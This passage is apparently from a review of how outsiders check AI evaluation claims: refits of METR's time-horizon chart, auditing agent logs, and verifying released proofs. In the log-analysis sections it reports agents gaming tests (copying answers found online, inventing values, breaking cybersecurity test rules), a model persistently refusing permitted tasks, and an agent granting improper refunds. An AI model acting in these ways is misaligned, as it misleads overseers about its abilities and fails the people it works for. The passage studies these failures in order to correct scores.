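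Another outside refit, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, used a separate curve for each model and reported a held-out Brier score of 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic (lower is better). Barry had also tried separate flexible curves, but they predicted new task families no better than a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think the results differ because their curve pools evidence from every model.

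They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons they had estimated themselves. METR's chart may therefore show general ability on these tasks better than it shows the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time. Gregory Lewis makes a related point in *General capability and capabilities generally*, calling the time-horizon chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

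### The growth rate

Every refit has found rapid growth over the observed years. The most direct test, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final trend. The intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, which shows how easy it has become to refit data that an evaluator has released.

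The growth rate is robust because most errors raise or lower all the horizons by the same factor, which doesn't change the slope of a line on a log scale. An error that grows with task length does change the slope, but only slightly over the full record. The longest tasks take humans about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of 13 doublings. If the recorded times for the longest tasks were twice the true times, that would add only one doubling.

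The same error matters much more over shorter periods. METR measured about a sixfold increase in the nine months after the original paper. That is about 2.6 doublings, so one spurious doubling would be a large part of the increase. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The data therefore support fast growth since 2019 more firmly than an acceleration in 2025.

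The blogger shash42 objected in *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that decided most of that year's results. shash42 also argued that the logistic formula makes an exponential trend almost inevitable, because a model that solves one more task will usually land on the trend line. A METR employee replied that the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and that raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each further task solved then multiplies the horizon by a similar factor. This explains the trend without making it an artefact, provided that longer tasks are harder. But it also means that the 2025 part of the trend depended on a handful of tasks.

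### The future shape of the trend

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fitted METR's data equally well. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the horizons of 15 frontier models. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

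That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR had minimized errors in their logarithms. As a result, the most recent models dominated the S-curve fit, and early models with horizons of seconds hardly affected it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. The ICML conference version has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

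Later models have already ruled out the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. METR estimated time horizons of about 110 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, frontier models released on either side of that date, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. For Opus 4.6, the lower end of METR's interval (5.3 hours) and the lowest of Barry's adjusted estimates (5 hours 9 minutes) are both above that ceiling.

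Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to reject. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base-model curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results from before that date can't be used to distinguish the two forecasts.

By then METR had trouble measuring the frontier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and from May the chart carried a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November METR published new results that included much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot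 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, though the evidence covers only a few months after the two forecasts diverge.

Jonas Moss took a different approach in a February 2026 reanalysis that Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian all cite. He built a Bayesian item response model to estimate task difficulties, model abilities and the trend over time together. Such a model starts from a rough prior estimate of each quantity and updates it with the data. Moss tried one trend in which horizons grew exponentially, two in which they grew faster than that, and one in which they levelled off. All four fitted the second data release about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067, but their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling-off trend almost never reached a horizon of one month.

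Kwa objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected some of the four curves to fit the earlier years badly. Moss added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although the trend now had a visible bend. Korenblit then fitted two straight lines that met in early 2024, the second much steeper than the first. The two lines fitted only slightly better than a single line, and Korenblit says the result only leans in their favour.

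Other outsiders have disagreed about whether growth is even faster. One post proposed a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse* disputes it. METR objects to fitting an S-curve because no slowdown has appeared, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

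### The 80% horizon

The level of the 80% horizon is much less certain than that of the 50% horizon. METR reads it off a curve with only two parameters rather than measuring it separately, so results at one end of the curve affect its values at the other. Kwa writes that the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought.

Moss found that "80% success" has two reasonable meanings. The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at tasks picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for some length, but half the tasks of that length are harder, with a 45% success rate, and half are easier, with a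 95% success rate. The overall rate is then 70%, so the tasks must be shorter for it to reach 80%.

In Moss's model, tasks of equal human time differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as one that takes 4.7 times as long. The two meanings therefore give results more than ten times apart:

| AI model | METR | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
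| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 21 min | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 min | about 110 min | about 5 min |

Moss first assumed that METR was calculating the typical figure. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all attempts on all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so its figure is closer to the marginal one. Moss withdrew his description but still doubted that METR's figure has a clear meaning.

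Barry also had a Bayesian model, in which the 80% horizons of leading AI models were about twice METR's. Moss's marginal figure for Opus 4.5 is about an eighth of METR's. Barry suspected that the gap came from tasks with estimated human times. Only about 60% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time, and Moss's model treats that error as a real difference in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain his shorter horizons. Better data on human times would help settle the question, but the public files contain only one time for each task, not the individual attempts behind it.

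The disagreement matters far more for what someone can delegate to an AI today than for long-range forecasts. When Moss forecast when AI would reach a 125-year horizon under his two faster trends, switching from the typical to the marginal definition moved the average date from about June 2030 to April 2031.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves: an AI agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute of human work in a task. Its success rate would then have a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, compared with METR's figure of 70 minutes.

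Fergus Hamilton later fitted Weibull curves, which allow the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value appears to mean falling risk. The value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant-risk explanation and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

Zhao showed that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 56% of two-hour tasks, a relative drop of 22%. The relative drop between four-hour and five-hour tasks is only 10%. The risk seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Zhao proved that any logistic horizon curve with β at or below 1 could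 come from constant risk in every task, and that even rising risk can't be ruled out.

Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. If the risk of failure is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task with the same risk per minute. If the risk rises during a task, success in two separate one-hour runs is more likely than success in one two-hour run.

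METR's runs agree with one another more than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were all passes or all failures, while the single-slope curve predicts about 60%. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao's main analyses found no AI model for which the evidence clearly favoured falling risk. The evidence pointed to rising risk for all five of the strongest models in the first data release, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the second release, Zhao could make this comparison for five of the ten strongest models, and the evidence pointed to rising risk for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, however, the evidence did not point to rising risk for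 any of the ten.

These results also depend on the assumption that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. Longer tasks might instead contain harder work per minute, which would produce the same pattern. METR's data can't separate the two explanations because they never include the same task at several lengths, so doing that would require new experiments. The existing results neither confirm nor refute Ord's original idea.

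### Criticisms that no refit can settle

All the refits take METR's tasks as given, and most also take its human times as a fair standard. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for each task. They cite critics including Nathan Witkin, who published *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026.

METR describes its human test-takers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. People who already know a project would also need less time than METR's test-takers, who were all new to the tasks. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. A faster group would have shortened all the horizons without much effect on the growth rate.

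A harder problem arises if METR gave the longest tasks to its best people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than the people who did the other tasks would have needed, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data on which person did which task, and has asked METR for it.

Measures that also use the human success rate depend even more on who took part. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human test-takers. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months by this measure, compared with 6.8 months by METR's over the same period. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, this measure gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 840,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks,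 its horizon would be 36 minutes. The human and AI curves are nearly parallel, so a small shift in one moves the point where they cross a long way.

Estimated times are most common among the longest tasks. Barry said that about 5 of the longest 30 have measured times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raised this problem and the privacy of the tasks. One of the METR paper's authors answered that good tasks are expensive, so METR had made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Kwa adds that random errors in the times had little effect on the trend. Neither answer rules out estimates that are consistently too long or too short. Finding out would require paying people to do the long tasks.

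The tasks also differ from ordinary work in that they come with full instructions, need no knowledge of a particular company, and have results that a program can score. Laboratories train AI models on problems with these features, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build such a test without overestimating real-world performance. METR found in its own studies that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

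Horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. A time horizon has little meaning for tasks where the time humans need barely predicts whether an AI will succeed, as METR found for questions about videos.

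Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated these horizons from Epoch index scores, so part of the gap may come from that conversion rather than METR's measurements. But a large gap is consistent with Kwa's warning that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon. Kwa defends the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks, but not the exact horizon of any model.

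For its November 2026 update, METR tested AI models on some work that needs judgment. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful.

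## Reading evaluation logs

METR's time-horizon fit treats every run's pass or fail mark as correct. To check a mark, an analyst has to read the run's evaluation log, also called a transcript. A log contains the instructions, the tool calls and their outputs, any error messages, the grading and sometimes the model's reasoning.

Even the instructions can be hard to reconstruct. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they come from the benchmark, the company that serves the model, and the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets a model act as an agent. These instructions can conflict. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a case from AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer anyway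 and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as an answer.

Agents can receive the same score for very different behavior. An agent that declines to answer a web task scores zero, and so does one that leaks the user's credit card details during the task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, adds that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

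### From a question to a corrected score

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines current practice from several evaluation bodies into one procedure. Its running example uses Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. The researchers ran each challenge ten times and got unexpectedly low scores.

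They started with a broad question, whether the evaluation had worked as intended. The purpose of an analysis determines which mistakes matter. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a search for agents that delete a database. Such events are rare, so a person can check every flagged log, and the main danger is missing a deletion. An analyst who wants to correct a score also has to worry about false alarms.

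The next step is to read some logs by hand. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing a mix of passes and failures, and of long and short runs. Some logs are especially likely to reveal a fault, such as those of very quick successes, runs that hit a limit, and failures on easy tasks by an agent that solved harder ones. In the Cybench logs, the researchers found agents that called a necessary step too dangerous or stopped halfway.

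That narrowed the question to refusals. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but models refused in many other ways, so they wrote a rubric, a set of written rules for labelling each log. It had four categories:

- The agent makes an earnest attempt.
- It refuses at some point but still makes real progress.
- It avoids the task without openly refusing.
- It refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

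The second category is needed because some models refuse at first and comply later. A yes-or-no label would group those runs with the ones in which the model never tried.

A language model then applied the rubric to every log. In early versions, the model sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, so the prompt had to make clear where the log began and ended. Labelling models also sometimes report things that aren't in the log. Dubois and colleagues recommend having the model give its reasoning and cite specific lines before it gives a label. They advise repeating all the checks whenever the analyst changes the labelling model.

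To check the model's labels, people read a sample of logs from every category, including logs the model did not flag, preferably without seeing the labels. They can then estimate precision, the share of flagged logs that have the fault, and recall, the share of faulty logs that the model flagged.

How to recompute the score depends on the fault. If the grader rejected a correct answer, the analyst counts the run as a pass. If the task was impossible, the analyst drops it for every model. If a tool broke during a run, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded without the fault, so the analyst should leave the run out or repeat it. Kapoor and colleagues note that finding out would mean restarting the run from the point of failure with the error corrected, which they couldn't afford.

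### How labelling errors change the result

Suppose an agent passes 300 of 1,000 runs. In 70 of the 700 failures, an overly strict grader rejected a correct answer, so the true pass rate is 37%. A labelling model flags 56 of those 70 failures, a recall of 80%. It also wrongly flags 63 of the 630 genuine failures, so it flags 119 in all, with a precision of 47%.

| Correction | Passes | Pass rate |
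|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 30.0% |
| Count every flagged failure as a pass | 419 | 41.9% |
| Count only flags that a person confirms | 356 | 35.6% |
| Also add the estimated misses | 370 | 37.0% |

Accepting every flag changes the score from 7 points too low to 5 points too high. The false alarms outnumber the real cases because there were nine times as many genuine failures that the model could mislabel.

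A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 119 flagged logs. The misses are harder to find, since they are 14 logs among the 581 that the model didn't flag. If a person reads 100 of those and finds two misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Since two misses have already been found, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 41, and the corrected pass rate could be anywhere from 35.8% to 39.7%.

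Many studies check only precision for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues read between 31 and 49 flagged logs for each of three rubrics and confirmed 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. They did not estimate recall because finding misses in such long logs would have taken far more work. Their counts are therefore good evidence that a behaviour occurs, but they may understate how often it does.

### Scores that are too high

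The Holistic Agent Leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues is the largest public collection of this kind. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and the team released all the logs. They used GPT-5 to label 2,184 logs from four benchmarks.

Kapoor and colleagues' most serious finding was that a scaffold for τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents, leaked test tasks to the model. The scaffold, an agent in the benchmark's official repository, gives the model worked examples before each task, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. They discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and they discarded every result from that scaffold. The final scores could not have revealed the leak, because a model that has seen the answers scores higher, just as a more capable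 model would.

Agents also found shortcuts on their own. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent came across the expected answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper, though in some of these runs it didn't use the answer. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published research by running its code. Some filled in plausible values when the code wouldn't run.

A shortcut raises the score only if the run passes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules of cybersecurity tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Those are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't show how much any score was inflated. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If almost every shortcut occurred in a failed run, the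 score needs little correction.

Evaluators who counted successful shortcuts have sometimes found only a few. CAISI checked its Cybench runs for solutions that the agent had found online and identified three for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for nine other models. Three undeserved passes would have added at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score on the 40 tasks, and less if it ran each task more than once. That change is modest, but it could alter a ranking because most of the other models gained nothing from online solutions.

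### Scores that are too low

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), Jerome Wynne and Cozmin Ududec examined 6,390 logs from nine models that each attempted 71 private cybersecurity tasks ten times. They did not name the models, which were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks by hand, then plotted the length of every log. About 30% of the logs for one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were variations on a refusal, which it usually entered through the tool for submitting flags. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader treated each refusal as a wrong flag and recorded the attempt as a failure.

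The refusals' effect on B4's score depends on how they were distributed across tasks, because the institute reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. A model that refused 30% of attempts at random would still have about seven tries at each task and would lose little, but one that refused every attempt at 30% of the tasks could not solve any of those tasks. B4 showed signs of the second pattern, as it hardly used its working tools on seven of ten unsolved tasks that Wynne and Ududec examined closely. They couldn't tell whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it hadn't attempted, and concluded that its true pass rate might be much higher.

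A refusal should count as a failure if the claim is about how useful the public version of a model is to an attacker, because an attacker would meet the same refusal. It should not count if the claim is about the model's underlying ability, since a different prompt might get around the refusal.

Other low scores come from strict graders. Kirgis and colleagues list two cases involving Anthropic's models. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

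### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger error in τ-Bench Airline, using runs of 13 models with a scaffold without the leak. In each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and must follow the airline's written policy. The usual score for reliability is pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five.

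The researchers looked for tasks that agents almost never passed, and especially tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write a rubric, had two language models apply it, and then checked every task themselves. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. In nine of these, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

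Without those tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score had understated reliability by nearly half. The average agent reliably solved 10.4 of the original 50 tasks, of which 10.0 were among the 25 sound tasks and only 0.4 among the 25 faulty ones.

Dropping any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would roughly double the score, even if the tasks were merely hard, so the size of the increase is not evidence that the tasks were faulty. The result depends on whether the faults are real, which readers can check in the policy and the answer key. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had already audited the same benchmark. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. If only those 20 are dropped, pass^5 is between 33% and 35%, still at least 60% higher than the published score.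 Most of the disagreement about individual tasks therefore does not change the conclusion.

The labelling models could not have produced the final list alone. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 on the final list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. An analyst who accepted all of GPT-5's flags would have thrown out 12 sound tasks.

The logs also showed that two agents with similar scores can carry different risks for an airline. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio.

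### Rechecking 150 failures

The three studies above relied on runs by the analysts' own teams or close collaborators. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 150 public logs and made no new runs. The logs came from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and all had been scored as failures. Two language models labelled every log. Two groups of people then separately labelled 104 of them, including every log on which the models had disagreed.

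The researchers concluded that 15.3% of the fail marks were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in 7 the task was impossible. One WebArena grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts it was asked for. In one OSWorld task, the agent was asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

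| Benchmark | Failures checked | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The samples are too small to give a precise error rate for any one benchmark. Five errors in 23 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, and none in 24 is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. The causes of the errors are more informative. WebArena's errors came from graders that matched answers too literally, while AssistantBench's came from the live web, where search engines failed or required proof that the user was human.

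The annotators disagreed. On the 104 logs that all of them labelled, the share of wrong marks was 7.7% according to one language model, 13.5% according to the other, and 13.5% and 20.2% according to the two groups of people. These logs were chosen to include the hardest cases, so disagreement on ordinary logs should be lower. Even so, the interval of 10.4% to 22.0% reflects only the size of the sample, not the choice of annotator.

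The log's contents also affect the result. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and repeated the labelling, one model found 8 grader errors instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10. An outsider using these models on text-only logs would have missed about 40% of the errors that the models found with screenshots.

The audit covers only failures, so it could reveal only errors that lower a score. Suppose an agent scored 40% on a benchmark with these error rates. Counting the grader errors as passes would raise its score to 46%, and then dropping the broken tasks would raise it to 48%. But if a tenth of its original passes were undeserved, the corrected score would be 44%, half the increase. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to do the same audit for passes.

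### How well models find faulty tasks

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested the labelling step itself. They wrote rubrics for four kinds of flaw and refined the prompts on one set of logs, some of which contained flaws they had planted. They then ran the final prompts on a separate set. People graded 742 logs from the second set, and the table compares the models' labels with the human ones.

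| Flaw | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6 recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| The agent had access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| A tool was broken | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The low precision for broken tools is mostly due to their rarity. GPT-5.4 correctly cleared 89% of the logs without this flaw. But if 30 of 1,000 logs have a broken tool, it will find 22 of them and wrongly flag about 107 others, so only about one flag in six is right.

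Many false alarms happened because the model didn't know what the benchmark was meant to test. Installing missing software is part of the challenge in CORE-Bench, but GPT-5.4 often labelled it a tool failure. On a benchmark built around conversations with a customer, the same model mistook the customer's messages for leaked information. More background in the prompt might prevent such mistakes, and Mohl and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on what labelling models can do.

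The human grades are also an imperfect standard. The graders could see the models' labels on this second set, which may have increased their agreement with the models. They also found only ten logs with a broken tool, so the interval for GPT-5.4's 74% recall runs from 42% to 100%.

The labels were still useful for deciding what to read. Mohl and colleagues used them to find several flaws that graders confirmed. In some CORE-Bench tasks, the files the agent received already contained the answer. In others, the grader accepted "blue" but rejected "light blue". Some descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, included the complete fix.

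They also calculated how many clean logs it takes to trust a benchmark. Suppose a flaw affects 5% of logs and a person notices it 80% of the time. Each log then has a 4% chance of revealing the flaw, and the chance of reading n logs without finding it is 0.96ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at about 75 logs. A labelling model with a recall of 50% would need about 120 logs. Reading ten logs and finding nothing wrong is therefore very weak evidence that a benchmark has no rare flaws.

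### Objections

Better benchmark design probably helps, since WorkArena, which checks records directly in the underlying business software, had no wrong marks in the audit of failures. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut, and that doing so gets harder as tasks get longer. Reading logs also supports better design, because designers can't fix a fault until someone finds it. In the τ-Bench leak, the faulty code was in the official repository, and the people who ran it didn't notice until they analysed the logs.

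An agent that finds an unexpected route to the answer can reasonably keep its pass if the same route will exist in real work, so the objection that only results matter is sometimes fair. But real work won't include a published copy of the benchmark with the answer in it, or a grader that accepts invented values. Even a legitimate pass may overstate an agent's usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests.

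Critics also say that log analysis replaces one unreliable grader with another. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a thousand-step task. Mohl and colleagues' results support this for guessable answers but not for broken tools. The practical solution is to treat labels as suggestions and publish the human checks. A corrected score deserves little weight without an estimate of false alarms and misses.

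Researchers can also mistake correlations in logs for causes. On CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 29% of runs in which they recovered from a failed search for a file, and in 10% of the others. Better agents may recover and succeed more often, so teaching an agent to recover might not triple its score. On AssistantBench, a crash or similar barrier occurred in 56% of failures and 2% of successes, but the rubric applied only to runs that ended without an answer, which made this contrast almost inevitable.

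### The cost of reading and the cost of running

The 21,730 leaderboard runs cost an average of $1.84 each. On average, one full pass cost $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive. Kapoor and colleagues skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

The UK AI Security Institute paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 long logs for one kind of statement, or about 33 pence per log. The run behind each log could use up to 2.5 million tokens. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues list for September 2025, that many input tokens cost about $3 with GPT-5 and $38 with Claude Opus 4.1, before any discount for repeated text. Checking a log for one kind of statement is therefore much cheaper than a new run, but ten such checks cost more than a new run with GPT-5. Rewriting a rubric and applying it again adds to the cost. Some newer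 tasks take 100 million tokens or more per run, according to Mohl and colleagues, so even reading their logs by machine is expensive.

CAISI says that reading every log by hand is prohibitively slow, but warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour such as cheating. One compromise is to use a model to choose which logs people read.

New runs and log analysis also reduce different errors. More runs of τ-Bench Airline would have made the 20.8% figure more precise, but would not have corrected an answer key that contradicted the policy. Reading a few logs before paying for the rest of the runs would often save money. With the leaked examples, it could have saved most of the $1,000.

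### Whose logs, and which claims they can test

Most of the evidence above comes from logs that outside evaluators generated themselves. Such logs can show whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and what they show also applies to a laboratory's own results on the same benchmark. If a laboratory reported that its agent reliably solved 70% of the original τ-Bench Airline tasks, readers would have good reason to ask how the agent had passed so many tasks with faulty answer keys.

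Outsiders' logs can also show how a public model behaves with a particular scaffold, but not whether a laboratory earned its published score, because the laboratory may have used different prompts, tools and limits. These choices make a large difference. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. A lower score from an outsider is therefore weak evidence against a laboratory's figure. The model itself may also differ. Kapoor and colleagues found that one hosting company had replaced a model with a newer version under the same name.

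Public leaderboards are a second source of logs; according to Kirgis and colleagues, SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench now release them along with scores. Anyone can use these logs to check whether an entry deserves its rank, much as Dong and colleagues checked failed runs on other benchmarks. An audit is most likely to change a ranking when the fault affects models unequally, as refusals and shortcuts do. A task that is impossible for every model lowers all the scores and mostly leaves the order unchanged.

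Outside researchers need a laboratory's own logs to determine whether the runs behind its announced score included looked-up answers, broken tools or refusals. The logs would also show how many attempts and how much computing time each task received. Laboratories rarely release them. If they released only a selection, outsiders could check whether those runs were graded correctly but could not estimate an error rate for the whole score.

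## Checking published outputs one by one

Some claims about AI rest on released objects, such as proofs, programs, test questions or crystal structures. Outsiders can examine these one at a time, which is often simpler than rescoring a whole set of outputs or searching transcripts for shortcuts. Examining an object can settle whether it is what its makers say it is, but not whether it is new or useful, or how often the system produces something as good, because those claims depend on facts outside the object. Some objects also take more work to check than others. A computer can check a proof without a person having to follow it, whereas checking a claimed new material takes an expert and sometimes a laboratory.

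### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author writes a theorem's statement and proof as code, and a component called the kernel checks that the proof derives the theorem from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a person or an AI.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced two results of this kind on 26 October 2026. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. Roughly, the conjecture is that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so there is much less focusing at a typical moment than in the worst case. 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October and that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day.

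The other result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether simple logical conditions on n true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows only as n log log n/√(log n). This is slower than n, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c above zero.

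*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper. The refutation still holds, since any exponent that grows more slowly than n is enough. But anyone who wants to use the paper's exact bound has to check the written argument.

Researchers also wanted a proof they could follow. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler ones, and Anthropic had released its own refutation. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification. A second proof is a useful check on a formal one, because a mistake in the Lean definitions would not carry over.

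### What the reader still has to check

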